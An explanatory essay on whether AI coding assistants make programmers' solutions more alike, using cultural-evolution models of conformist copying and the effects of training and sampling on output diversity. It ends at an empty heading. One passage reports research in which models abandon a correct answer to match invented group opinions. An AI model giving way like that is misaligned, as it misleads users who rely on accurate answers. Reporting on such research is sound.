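# Do AI coding assistants trained on popular code make programmers' solutions more alike?

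## The question and the terms it needs

AI coding assistants are programs that write and change software at a user's request. They use a language model, which is a statistical model trained on very large amounts of text and published code. Current assistants, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, work as agents, meaning they read a project's files, install packages, edit code and run tests on their own. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 84 percent of developers used AI tools or planned to. Because so many programmers send similar requests to a few models, researchers have begun to ask whether the resulting software is becoming more alike, and whether good techniques that only a minority uses are disappearing.

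The request "add caching to this service" leaves almost all of the implementation open. A cache stores the results of slow work, such as a database query, so that a program can reuse them without repeating the work. Whoever adds one must choose a language feature (such as a plain dictionary or a wrapper around existing functions), a library (or none), an algorithm for discarding old entries, and default values such as how long an entry stays valid.

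Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* shows two answers to the prompt "add caching". Amplifying, which sells tests of this kind to makers of developer tools, gave the prompt to Claude Code in one small Python project, using different models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the older model, proposed Redis, a separate server program that keeps data in memory and can be shared by several processes, with entries that expire after 5 minutes. Claude Fable 5, a newer model, wrote its own cache using a Python dictionary, with a default expiry of 30 seconds and a rule that removes a stale entry when the program next reads it. The accompanying explanation was sensible: the project had no Redis server and ran as a single process. Sonnet's plan was also sensible for a service that is expected to grow. The user specified none of these details, so the models chose them.

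A delegated choice is a decision that the user leaves out of the request, so the assistant makes it. Developers often omit libraries from their prompts and may not know which ones a task needs, as Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) note in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*. According to *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026), a model fills such a gap with a plausible default instead of stopping. But assistants do sometimes stop to ask. When Ong and Vikati (2026) sent Claude Code 2,430 open-ended prompts that named no tool, in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, it asked a clarifying question instead of recommending anything in 136 cases, just under 6 percent.

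### How a model arrives at one answer

Developers build a code model in two broad stages. In pre-training, they feed a neural network text and code, much of it from public repositories, and adjust the network until it is good at predicting the next token (a word, a symbol or a piece of one). The result is a base model, which can continue a text and do little else. Its predictions follow the habits of the people who wrote the code. For example, programs that involve chance often start from a fixed number, called a random seed, so that others can reproduce the results. Programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, as Burtch (2026) recounts in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*. A model trained on their code will give 42 a high probability as the seed, although most developers think the particular value is unimportant.

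Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes training on example answers from training on preferences, in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. For code, developers often add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an answer earns a reward when it passes an automatic check, such as a program's tests. Another survey, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), covers this method. When the check is a set of tests, the reward depends on whether the code works, and an unusual solution earns nothing extra. Example answers can also come from other models, which can pass on their habits. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a code model's developers had leading language models generate training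 data and then filtered it, partly by running the code.

The finished network still produces a set of probabilities for the next token. The software around it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. Each reply is therefore one sample from a distribution of possible replies, and the user usually sees only that one.

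Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, showed the distribution by asking six leading models to fill the blank in each of ten English sentences 100 times and counting the words. After the most frequent word, they counted up to three runners-up per sentence that each appeared in at least 5 percent of the replies. Across all ten sentences, Gemini 4 Argon had two such runners-up and Claude Opus 5.5 had eight. Both models ran at the neutral temperature of 1, so the difference came from the probabilities they learned in training.

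### Copying, with and without bias

Cultural evolution, the study of how customs and techniques spread from person to person, has exact terms for describing how coding assistants may be making solutions more alike. A variant is one of several ways of doing the same job. For example, Redis and a hand-written dictionary are variants of a cache, and 42 and 7 are variants of a random seed.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 comparable services use Redis. Under unbiased copying, a newcomer adopts Redis with a probability of 60 percent, and the shares stay the same on average. Under conformist bias, the probability is higher than 60 percent. Kunst and Mesoudi (2024), in *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, explain the difference with a society in which 60 percent of people eat with chopsticks. In their model, even a weak conformist bias, expressed as a power to which the shares are raised, eventually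 spreads the initially most common variant to the whole population. Payoff bias means adopting a variant because it performs better, whatever its share, as when a programmer measures two caches under load and keeps the faster one. "Bias" here means a departure from copying at random and implies no blame.

Morgan, Acerbi and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?*, note that copying the majority works very well when individuals decide independently and each picks the right option more often than chance. A thousand programmers who accept one coding assistant's default have not decided independently, so a later programmer who counts each of their projects as a separate vote for that default will overestimate the evidence for it.

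The same terms describe a model. If 60 percent of the relevant code in its training data uses Redis and 60 percent of its answers use Redis, the model reproduces the shares without bias. If 95 percent of its answers use Redis, it behaves like a conformist copier. If it uses Redis where several processes must share data and the dictionary where only one process runs, the pattern looks like payoff bias.

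Much recent research uses "conformity" differently, to mean a model's tendency to give way to other speakers in a conversation. These studies follow Solomon Asch's experiment from the 1950s, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing others unanimously give a wrong answer. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show a language model that correctly named Peterhouse as the oldest Cambridge college, then switched to King's College after the other participants in the dialogue gave that answer. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found the effect in all six models they tested. When ten invented participants favoured a word that the model itself sometimes wrote, that word's share of the model's answers rose by 49 percentage points on average. When they favoured a word far in meaning from the model's own choice, its share did not change. In *Large Language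 Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) distinguish shifts that serve an accurate judgement from shifts that avoid conflict with a group. All of these effects depend on opinions stated in the prompt. Conformist bias, by contrast, concerns the shares of variants in a population or a body of training code, and can operate when a programmer works alone and nobody has voiced an opinion.

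### Narrow answers, alike work, lost practices

People discussing AI and software often treat three separate claims as one: that a model's answers to a request vary little, that its users' finished work becomes alike, and that good but rare practices disappear. Each claim can be true without the next one being true.

Narrowness is a property of the model, and researchers can measure it by repeating a prompt. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, gave models programming tasks whose descriptions allowed several readings. One task was to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number of any kind every time, although the intended answer was the largest whole number. Its answers gave no sign that the description was ambiguous.

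Programmers' work can vary even when an assistant's answers are narrow, because people phrase requests differently, reject suggestions and rewrite what they accept. Burtch raises this objection to studies that infer a monoculture from model output alone. The project's existing code also influences the assistant. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, tested four coding agents on six choices between equally correct implementations, such as whether a web service should return an identifier as a number or as text. In an empty project, all four agents had the same default on each choice. When the existing code for the same resource, and the rest of the project, consistently did the opposite, the agents followed the code in 359 of 360 runs. Their instructions told them to respect existing conventions, which makes the result less surprising, though many real projects give the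 same instruction. Shared defaults should therefore have the most effect in new projects, which have no precedent to follow.

Defaults also differ between assistants. Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had the same top choice in only 7 of 12 tool categories. Even if each agent chooses from a narrow range of tools, people using different agents can still end up with different tools.

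More similar work also doesn't necessarily mean that practices have been lost, because average similarity mostly reflects what the majority does. In the contest submissions that Burtch studied, wording converged most among programs that already resembled one another, while the most distinctive programs stayed about as distinctive as before. A valuable practice can also disappear while the average barely changes. Suppose 98 of 100 services use one technique and the other 2 use a different one because it suits their case. Two services drawn at random, with repeats allowed, have about a 96 percent chance of matching. If those 2 services switch to the common technique, the chance rises by only about 4 percentage points, to 100 percent, even though the other technique is no longer used.

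Greater similarity would be a loss if it displaced a rare but correct practice, meaning a minority variant that was the better choice in the case at hand. Which variant is better depends on circumstances. For example, a dictionary cache that suits a single process can return outdated data once a service runs in several processes, because each keeps its own copy.

### Alike in what?

Two programs can be alike at one level and different at another. The lowest level is names and layout, meaning what the variables and files are called and how the code is arranged. The next levels up are libraries, then algorithms (the methods that solve the problem), and finally architecture, which is how a system is divided into parts and how those parts connect. In the two caching answers, for example, both models put their code in a new file called cache.py and gave it operations to get, set and delete entries,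 but one design relied on an external server and the other on nothing outside the program.

Findings differ depending on whether a study compares wording, algorithms or system design. Burtch compared 61,565 public submissions to machine-learning contests and found that their wording had become more alike since assistants arrived, but found no sign that their approaches had. This fits the idea that contestants delegate names and routine steps but keep the main method for themselves. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), a laboratory study, found that participants' solutions to algorithmic problems were more alike when written with a language model, even among correct solutions. It found no such effect for system design tasks. The contest and laboratory results can both be right, because contestants trying to climb a leaderboard have reasons to look for a different method that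 don't apply to participants in a short session.

Similar code also has benefits. Familiar names and libraries make a project easier for a new programmer to read, and a well-known library has many users who report its errors. Twist and colleagues criticize the habit of choosing popular defaults but grant that it can speed up early versions of a program and help software from different authors work together. In the laboratory study, participants with a language model wrote correct, working code significantly more often. Marchezan and colleagues treat similarity as a description of a body of code, separate from its quality, and point out that more variation need not mean more useful solutions. Agreement on a seed value or a variable name does almost no harm.

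Sameness can cause harm when many projects depend on one component. Burtch mentions the recent disruptions at Amazon Web Services and CrowdStrike, where a fault at a single supplier affected many organisations at once. The harm can also be slower. Marchezan and colleagues warn that too much sameness could make software developers as a community less able to explore alternatives.

### What each kind of evidence can show

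Mathematical models of copying show what follows from a given rule, but not whether programmers or assistants follow that rule. Repeating a prompt measures how narrow a model's answers are but cannot explain why. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that a tool with 90 percent of the recommendations may be the best one or merely the most frequent in the training data. Experiments that compare programmers with and without an assistant can establish cause and effect, though only for the tasks and the few hours that the experimenters chose. Published code shows finished work on a large scale, but its history seldom records who used an assistant. Marchezan and colleagues found no consistent rise in similarity across 50 long-lived projects, but could label the years after ChatGPT's release only as "potentially" assisted. Even a clear trend would not reveal the mechanism. *Conformity cannot be identified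 based on population-level signatures* (Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2016) used simulations to show that the curve researchers had taken as a sign of conformist copying also arises without it. Documented failures show that a common pattern can be wrong, but not how often. Training experiments change one step in the making of a model and compare the answers before and after, so they give the most direct evidence on how developers could keep rarer solutions available.

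## What cultural evolution theory says about copying the majority

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson precisely defined conformist bias in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), which applied the mathematics of population genetics to customs and skills. In 1998, Joseph Henrich and Boyd modelled when evolution favours people who copy in this way. Both works follow whole populations through many rounds of copying. A slight lean towards the common choice is hard to see in any single decision, but it can determine the outcome across many people's decisions.

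Kunst and Mesoudi write the rule for two variants, A and B, as

P(A) = x^f / (x^f + (1 − x)^f)

where x is A's current share of the population, P(A) is the probability that the next person adopts A, and f is the conformity exponent. When f is 1, the bottom of the fraction is x + (1 − x), which equals 1, so P(A) is simply x and the shares stay where they are. When f is 2 and A has 60 percent, the top is 0.36 and the bottom is 0.36 + 0.16, so the next person adopts A with a probability of 69 percent.

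An exponent barely above 1 leads to the same place more slowly. Under this rule, each round of copying raises the ratio of A to B to the power f. A split of 60 to 40 is a ratio of 1.5. With f at 1.1 the ratio becomes 1.56, which is a share of 61 percent. The gain of one point looks negligible, but the next round starts from the larger ratio, so the gains compound. If everyone chooses afresh in each round, A passes 99 percent in the 26th round. With f at 2 it takes four. Even a variant that starts at 51 percent gets there, in 50 rounds at the weaker exponent. Nothing in the calculation depends on whether A is any good. (A language model's temperature setting has the same mathematical form as this exponent, which the next section takes up.)

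### A better variant against the majority

To add quality to the picture, it helps to start from Boyd and Richerson's own version of the rule, which Kendal, Giraldeau and Laland (2009), in *The evolution of social learning rules*, also use. Each newcomer looks at three people. If all three use the same variant, the newcomer adopts it. If two of them use A, an unbiased copier adopts A two times out of three, and a conformist does so more often. A number D, between 0 and 1, sets how much more often, and at D = 1 the newcomer always sides with the two. Averaging over all the threes that a newcomer might meet gives A's share after the round, p′, in terms of its share before, p:

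p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The last factor is positive when A has more than half the population and negative when it has less.

Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018), in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, give an equally simple rule for people who prefer one variant. Each person meets one other at random. A user of B who meets a user of A always switches, but a user of A who meets a user of B sometimes refuses. If b is the proportion of those meetings that end in refusal, A's share grows by b p(1 − p) in each round. Adding the two effects gives

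p′ = p + p(1 − p)[b + D(2p − 1)]

where b now stands for the better variant's advantage and D for the strength of conformity. Kendal and colleagues treat payoff bias and conformity as alternative rules, but Henrich (2001), in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, had already put a preference for the practice itself and a pull towards the majority into one account of how innovations spread.

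A's share stands still when the square bracket equals zero. Solving b + D(2p − 1) = 0 for p gives the adoption threshold:

p* = 1/2 − b/(2D)

If D = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 1/2 − 1/6, or one third. A better practice that 20 percent of people use shrinks to about 18.7 percent in one round, because the pull of the majority outweighs its advantage. If 40 percent use it, it grows to about 41 percent, even though it is still in the minority. After ten rounds, the practice that started at 20 percent falls to about 7 percent, and the one that started at 40 percent reaches about 60 percent. These values of b and D are illustrative, not measured.

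A larger advantage lowers the threshold. With D still at 0.3, an advantage of 0.2 reduces it to 17 percent, and an advantage of 0.3 removes it. A new technique starts with almost no users, so under this rule it can spread only if its advantage is at least as large as the strength of conformity. Techniques that are only slightly better are therefore the most likely to fail.

People who test things for themselves can make a variant common enough to pass the threshold. Henrich describes a farmer who sows a small patch with a new wheat and switches only if it clearly outyields the old one. Such trials add adopters however rare the new wheat is, but Henrich doubted that they drive most change. If everyone learned by testing, adoption would be fastest at the start, when the most people have yet to switch. Most of the more than 3,000 studies of how innovations spread instead show an S-shaped curve.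 Hybrid corn in two Iowa farming communities, for example, spread slowly for a long time and then rapidly. Henrich concluded that biased copying must dominate. Critics have since disputed this inference from the shape of a curve to how individuals choose.

### When the majority is worth following

When people judge independently and are usually right, copying the majority works better in larger groups. If each person picks the better of two variants 60 percent of the time, the majority among three people is right 65 percent of the time, and the majority among eleven is right 75 percent of the time. But if a tempting mistake lowers each person's accuracy to 40 percent, the majority among eleven is right only 25 percent of the time, and a conformist does worse than someone who decides alone.

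Copying also removes the independence this depends on. *Conformity in mate choice* (Nöbel, Jacquet and colleagues, 2022), a review of conformity in people and animals, recounts an example from economics in which one of two neighbouring restaurants is crowded and the other nearly empty. A newcomer sensibly picks the crowded one. But if the first few diners happened to choose the worse restaurant, everyone after them repeats the error, and the crowd reflects those few choices. Economists call this an informational cascade. It is fragile because reliable ratings would let later diners ignore the crowd. A published speed comparison of two libraries could do the same for programmers.

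Conformity is beneficial only if conditions stay stable for long enough. In Kendal and colleagues' model, some individuals discover useful behaviour for themselves, while others copy it with less effort but risk learning something out of date. Conformist copying can take over when the environment seldom changes, and the population is then better off than one made up only of discoverers. A population made up only of conformist copiers, however, can keep a useful behaviour only if its chance of going out of date in one generation is below one in nine, even at D = 1. If that chance is 5 percent, a behaviour that starts above about 56 percent settles near 94 percent, and one that starts lower dies out.

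Nöbel and colleagues draw the same contrast from a wider set of models. Conformists consult many others, so they seldom pick up a one-off mistake, but this also makes them slow to adopt anything new, and they can keep repeating behaviour that no longer works. Some individual learning helps them adapt. When researchers changed the rewards for great tits that had settled into a tradition, both individual birds and whole populations moved away from the old technique. Programmers can face a similar change when a library alters or replaces a function that most existing code still uses. The section on wrong common patterns describes real cases.

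Copying the majority works best where conditions differ from place to place and individuals move between places, because a migrant who copies the local majority quickly acquires what works there. This benefit depends on the majority being local, whereas a coding assistant's training data pool code from websites, scientific scripts, games and banking systems. The most common choice in that pool may be unusual for a particular kind of project. Agents tend to follow the local majority in a project's existing code, but a new project has no existing code to follow.

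Groups of conformists can also stay different from one another, with each group keeping its own common variant. Boyd and Richerson's successors emphasized this as an explanation of how neighbouring communities keep distinct customs, but *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* (2024) uses a model to attribute that effect to the enforcement of norms instead. In both accounts, variety across the groups depends on their not all copying from one source.

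### More than two variants

Programmers usually have more than two options, and this weakens the position of a better minority variant further. Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022), in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, extended the three-person rule to any number of variants. Each variant's share changes by

D p(p − S)

where S is the sum of the squares of all the shares. Suppose five caching libraries hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent. S is then 22.5 percent. The two most common libraries gain at first and the other three lose. As the leader pulls ahead, S rises and overtakes the runner-up's share, so the runner-up also begins to fall. Denton and colleagues prove that the variant that was most common at the start always ends up with everyone, unless several tie for first place, in which case they divide the population equally. No majority is necessary, and 30 percent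 is enough.

Knowing only the share of one variant can therefore mislead. Suppose two fertilizers are each used by half the farmers, and a new one takes a few customers from both. An analysis that counts only "new" against "not new" correctly predicts that conformity will eliminate the new fertilizer, but it misses the larger effect, which is that whichever old fertilizer lost fewer customers will now drive out the other.

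Pure conformity always brings this simple ending, however many people each newcomer consults. Other behaviour appears when copiers favour rare variants (anti-conformity), or conform to some samples and not to others. An earlier paper from the same group (2020) found that shares could then cycle for ever with five or more role models and fluctuate chaotically with ten or more. People seem to conform more when they have more options. Denton and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants picked the longest of two to six lines and conformed more strongly when there were more lines. With four options, a variant used by 30 percent already stands out as more popular than the 25 percent expected by chance.

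### One teacher and many learners

Variation can also disappear without any conformist bias if everyone learns from the same few sources. In *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022) simulated 1,000 individuals who learned from randomly chosen teachers, with only a limited number, R, able to teach in each round. They then calculated the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population where every member is equally likely to serve as a teacher and chance alone would change the variants' shares as fast as in the simulated one. It equalled R, so a population of 1,000 with ten teachers behaves like a population of ten. Both of their measures of diversity fell as R fell.

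Two learners pick the same teacher with probability 1/R, so when R is 1 every learner leaves the round with the same variant, and only new inventions bring back variety. Deffner and colleagues use a different comparison to show the effect on the number of variants. In a steady population of 500 where one learner in ten invents something new, they expect 223 different variants. In a population of 1,000 that had shrunk to ten individuals ten generations earlier, the effective size is about 92, and they expect 41.

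They also found that when they connected two populations, exchanging a few individuals raised diversity sharply, and more exchange added little. If the result carries over to software, a minority of programmers who learn from books, colleagues or other tools could do a lot to keep a variety of solutions in use.

A few assistants that answer millions of programmers look like an extreme case of one-to-many teaching. But each of Deffner and colleagues' simulated teachers passes on a single variant, while a language model has a probability for every variant it learned. If it answered in proportion to human practice, one model could pass the whole range on to its users. How far a shared assistant narrows practice depends on how much narrower its answers are than the code it was trained on, because users can't learn a variant from it that it never produces.

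### Machines as cultural models

Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) argue in *Machine culture* that machines now take part in all three processes of cultural evolution, and are not just tools that people copy. Machines create new variants, pass existing ones on, and influence which ones people adopt, for example by ranking and recommending. They describe a chatbot as a "cultural model", the field's term for someone from whom others learn.

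The best-documented case that Brinkmann and colleagues discuss, the board game Go, points away from sameness. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. It estimated that a human would make one of its moves only once in 10,000 times. The quality of professional play had barely improved since 1950, but it rose suddenly after the match. Players adopted some of the program's moves and also began to invent moves unlike the program's or those of earlier players. Learning from a single program therefore led to more exploration. However, Brinkmann and colleagues contrast AlphaGo, which improved by playing against itself, with language models, which mainly learn to reproduce what people have written.

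For code, that contrast has weakened since 2023, because developers now also train models by trial and error against automatic tests. But these tests, unlike the goal of winning at Go, do little to push a model away from common code that already passes. In a list of likely effects that they call tentative, Brinkmann and colleagues say models could preserve rare knowledge and make it easier to find, or erode it where training data are sparse.

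A language model resembles the learner in the copying rule because it takes in the shares of many variants and then produces one of them, but it differs in three ways. The theory's learner counts people, while training data contain text, so a template that one company has pasted into a hundred projects may count as much as a hundred separate decisions. The learner adopts one variant and keeps it, while a model selects a variant again for each request. The theory also updates the shares in every round, but a model keeps what it learned until its developers train a new version, so it can keep recommending a practice for some time after programmers have started abandoning it.

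The largest difference is that programmers can reject or change the model's suggestions. Suppose that half of all programmers take the suggestions of an assistant with a conformity exponent of 2, and the other half copy human practice without bias. A variant with a 60 percent share then rises to about 65 percent in one round, instead of 69 percent. Partial use slows the drift but does not reverse it. Reversing it would require some programmers to choose on quality strongly enough to outweigh the assistant's conformity, and b in the threshold formula represents the strength of that choice.

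Reliance on AI could also slow improvement. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) model people who imitate the most skilled person within reach. Most attempts fall short, but results vary, and a few imitators surpass the original and become the next generation's example. Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both the average shortfall and the spread of results. In the model, using AI as a complement, for suggestions, cuts the shortfall by 20 percent and the spread by 5 percent. Using it as a substitute, to do most of the work, cuts both by half.

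The population with substitute users did better at first, but the one with complement users overtook it after 18 generations because progress depends on the group's best result rather than its average. For the distribution in this model, the best of 1,000 imitators beats the typical result by about seven and a half times the spread, so halving the spread lowers the best result substantially. When individuals compared their skill with other people's, however, substitute use displaced the alternatives because it gave each user a better result straight away. Complement use survived only where strong boundaries between groups allowed the more inventive groups to outcompete the others. The percentages are assumptions, so the model shows how a useful tool could slow a field down but does not show whether coding assistants do.

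### Programmers who copied one another

Programmers copied each other's code long before AI assistants existed. Online contests run from 1998 to 2012 by MathWorks, the company that makes the programming language MATLAB, recorded this copying in unusual detail. Participants had a week to write a program for a problem too hard to solve exactly in that time, so entries could always be improved. Once an entry was scored, everyone could see its score and code, and build on it. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, analysed 47,967 entries to 19 contests, which had about 120 participants each on average.

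Participants copied heavily from one another. Miu and colleagues measured the similarity of two entries by the lines they shared, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the later contests, participants could not see one another's work at first, and most entries from that stage had little in common. When participants could see the code, half of all entries scored above 0.9 against the current leader. Only 3.8 percent had new code in at least half their lines. The number of different lines in circulation fell as each contest went on.

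Results still improved, and the best solution in a contest scored on average 40 times better than the first. Only about 6 percent of entries took the lead. Among those, small changes to the existing leader outnumbered large departures by 16 to 1, but a successful large departure improved the score about 11 times as much as a successful small change. Most large departures failed, some badly. Miu and colleagues warn that participants could get stuck on a solution that was not the best available because so much work had already gone into refining it.

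The participants converged on one program by copying the entry with the best score. Entries resembled the current leader far more often than they resembled the other entries submitted after it. This was payoff bias, which can look like conformist bias from outside, and it still reduced variety. In a follow-up, *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*, Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2020) found that most of the progress came from participants who switched between copying and innovating as the situation required, and that people also paid attention to prestige.

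Unlike everyday programming, the contests gave every solution an exact public score. A developer choosing a caching library for a small service has no such score, and can usually see a library's popularity more easily than its performance in that service. Payoff bias was strong among the contestants partly because the organisers had measured each solution's performance for them.

### Why a curve does not reveal the copying rule

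Miu and colleagues could tell the two kinds of bias apart because they had the score, time and text of each entry. Many studies know only each variant's share of the population. As a shortcut, they often plot the probability of adopting a variant against its share. Unbiased copying gives a straight line, while conformist copying gives an S-shaped curve that lies below the line for minority variants and above it for majority ones.

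Acerbi and colleagues simulated ten copying rules in groups of 100 and found the S-shape under two that involve no conformist bias. In one, everyone copied at random from the same five individuals. A group that small is usually more uniform than the population, so the variant most common among the five spreads more often than expected from its share of the population. In the other, individuals preferred one of the variants.

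Smaldino and colleagues objected that the second result came from the set-up. Every run began with an even split, and the simulation combined runs in which individuals preferred A with runs in which they preferred B. Neither set of runs gives an S-shaped curve on its own. The result for the five demonstrators held up, but only for small groups. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018), in *Reply to 'Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission'*, answered that real experiments pool their data in the same way and that small groups with a few leaders are common. They later withdrew one supporting argument, about a study of great tits, in an *Author Correction* (2019). Their main advice, that a pattern in a population is better for ruling out a copying rule than for proving one, still holds.

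The disputed case, in which people copy from only a few demonstrators, is the closest to coding assistants. If most programmers take suggestions from a handful of models, their choices could trace an S-shaped curve even if no model or programmer had a conformist bias. Convergence alone would not show such a bias either, because a shared preference can also produce it. *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity* (2012) reports an experiment with cards on which people could write or draw. Participants slightly preferred writing and otherwise copied roughly in proportion to what they saw. The paper calculates that a display of only drawings would gradually become about 80 percent writing.

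Better evidence comes from following individual choices. Acerbi and colleagues recommend measuring what people choose when they have nobody to copy, and checking whether everyone else is copying a few individuals. McElreath, Bell and colleagues (2008), in *Beyond existence and aiming outside the laboratory*, worked on estimating frequency-dependent and payoff-biased learning separately. When only population data exist, change over time helps more than a snapshot. In *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution*, Kandler, Wilder and Fortunato (2017) simulated populations with different routes of transmission. They could distinguish the routes better by how long a variant stayed the most common than by the mix of variants at one moment.

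Testing whether programmers copy the majority means recording what the assistant suggested, what alternatives the programmer knew about, and what went into the finished code. A language model is easier to examine because an experimenter can send it the same request hundreds of times, without showing it earlier answers, and compare how often each solution appears in its replies with how often it appears in its training code.

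## How training and sampling turn common patterns into defaults

The stages of training a code model, and the sampling that produces its answers, differ in how they treat different ways of solving the same problem. Some steps reproduce how often each solution appears in the data, some favour the most common solution, and some favour solutions that pass a check. An assistant's answers can therefore be much less varied than the code it learned from.

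### Pre-training reproduces the shares

In pre-training, the model receives a penalty at every token, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in a certain kind of project 70 percent of programs use Redis for caching and 30 percent use a dictionary. If the model gives Redis a probability of q, its average penalty for that choice is

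−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when q is 0.7. A model that exaggerated the majority by giving Redis 90 percent would average 0.76. So the best possible predictor reproduces the shares exactly, which is unbiased copying.

These shares are for a particular context, not for the training data as a whole. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, gave base models 100 different openings to the same request, some playful and some formal. When the task was to name a random digit, one opening produced mostly 7 and another mostly 1. Similarly, a base model should use different libraries when continuing a scientific script than when continuing a web service, because its defaults depend on the preceding text.

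Real models fall short of the best possible predictor, especially on rare variants, where errors add little to the training penalty. Suppose a model gives a variant only a tenth of its true share. This error adds 0.46 to the average penalty if the true share is 30 percent, but only 0.014 if it is 1 percent, so training does much less to correct it for the rare variant. The model also trains on fewer examples of how to use the rare variant properly, so it is more likely to make mistakes when it does write one.

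### Temperature works as a conformity exponent

To apply a temperature T, the sampling software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. This is the conformity rule from the previous section with f = 1/T. If Redis has 70 percent and the dictionary 30 percent, a temperature of 0.5 squares both shares, and Redis gets 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5 percent of the answers. At 0.2 the power is 5 and Redis gets about 98.6 percent. Greedy sampling, which always takes the most likely token, gives Redis 100 percent. A temperature above 1 brings the shares closer together.

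The previous section's five caching libraries had shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent. A temperature of 0.5 raises the leader's share to 40 percent, and 0.2 raises it to 64 percent. Many systems also apply a cut-off called top-p, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total and discards the rest. With top-p at 0.9, the smallest library would never appear, even at a temperature of 1. Sampling makes the shares more unequal only once per answer, not repeatedly as conformist copying does in a population, unless those answers later become training data.

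Temperature sampling matches the conformity rule exactly only when a single token determines the choice. The software applies the temperature to each token in turn, and a choice of library usually takes several tokens. Suppose a model begins a Python file with "import" 60 percent of the time and with "from" 40 percent. After "import", it is equally likely to choose redis or cachetools. After "from", it always chooses the standard-library module functools. Functools is then the most common choice at 40 percent, compared with 30 percent for each of the others. The conformity rule at T = 0.5 would raise its share to 47 percent. Token-by-token sampling at the same temperature lowers it to 31 percent because it first increases the lead of "import" over "from", and greedy sampling never produces functools because it always picks "import".

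Temperature explains only part of the sameness in current models. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) put each question from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, to a post-trained model ten times. All ten answers were essentially the same for 62 percent of the questions at a temperature of 0.3, and for 38 percent at 1.5. Users of many leading models can't change the temperature. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) requested a temperature of 0 from 105 models, and the answers of 47 of them, including every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5, varied as much as they had before the request. For these models, the probabilities learned in training matter more than any setting a user can adjust.

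### Learning from examples and raters

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The penalty is the same as in pre-training, so this is again unbiased copying, but from a much smaller population. If another model wrote most of the examples, the patterns common in its output can outweigh those common in public code, much as when many learners copy a few teachers.

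Preference training comes next and can considerably strengthen a majority preference. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices. In the standard version, the odds that raters prefer A to B are e^(r(A) − r(B)). If 60 percent prefer A, the odds are 1.5 and the scores differ by about 0.41. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from its starting probabilities.

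Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, examine the solution to which this training tends. The final probability of an answer y is proportional to

(starting probability of y) × e^(r(y)/β)

With two answers, the final odds equal the starting odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β, so 1/β works as a conformity exponent on the raters' votes. Suppose the model starts with equal odds and 60 percent of raters prefer A. If β is 1, the model gives A 60 percent of the time. If β is 0.1, the raters' odds of 1.5 are raised to the tenth power, which gives odds of about 58 to 1, so the model gives A about 98 percent of the time. With no penalty (β = 0), even a 51 percent preference leads the model to give A every time. Xiao and colleagues call the near-disappearance of minority preferences *preference collapse*.

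Setting β to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the starting probabilities matter too. If the model starts out giving the common variant a 70 percent share and 60 percent of raters prefer that variant, its final share is 78 percent, more one-sided than either the training code or the raters. Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and found that the starting model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were far more even. They suspect that length contributes. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer can be far less likely than an equally good short one.

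Preference training can also make a rare variant more common. If a variant starts at 10 percent and 60 percent of raters prefer it, its share rises to only 14 percent at β = 1 but to 86.5 percent at β = 0.1. This resembles payoff bias if the raters recognise better code, and conformity if they favour what looks familiar. The formula describes training that runs to completion. Developers often stop early, which reduces the bias, but Xiao and colleagues point out that the training is still moving towards the same one-sided result.

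### Why passing the tests is not enough

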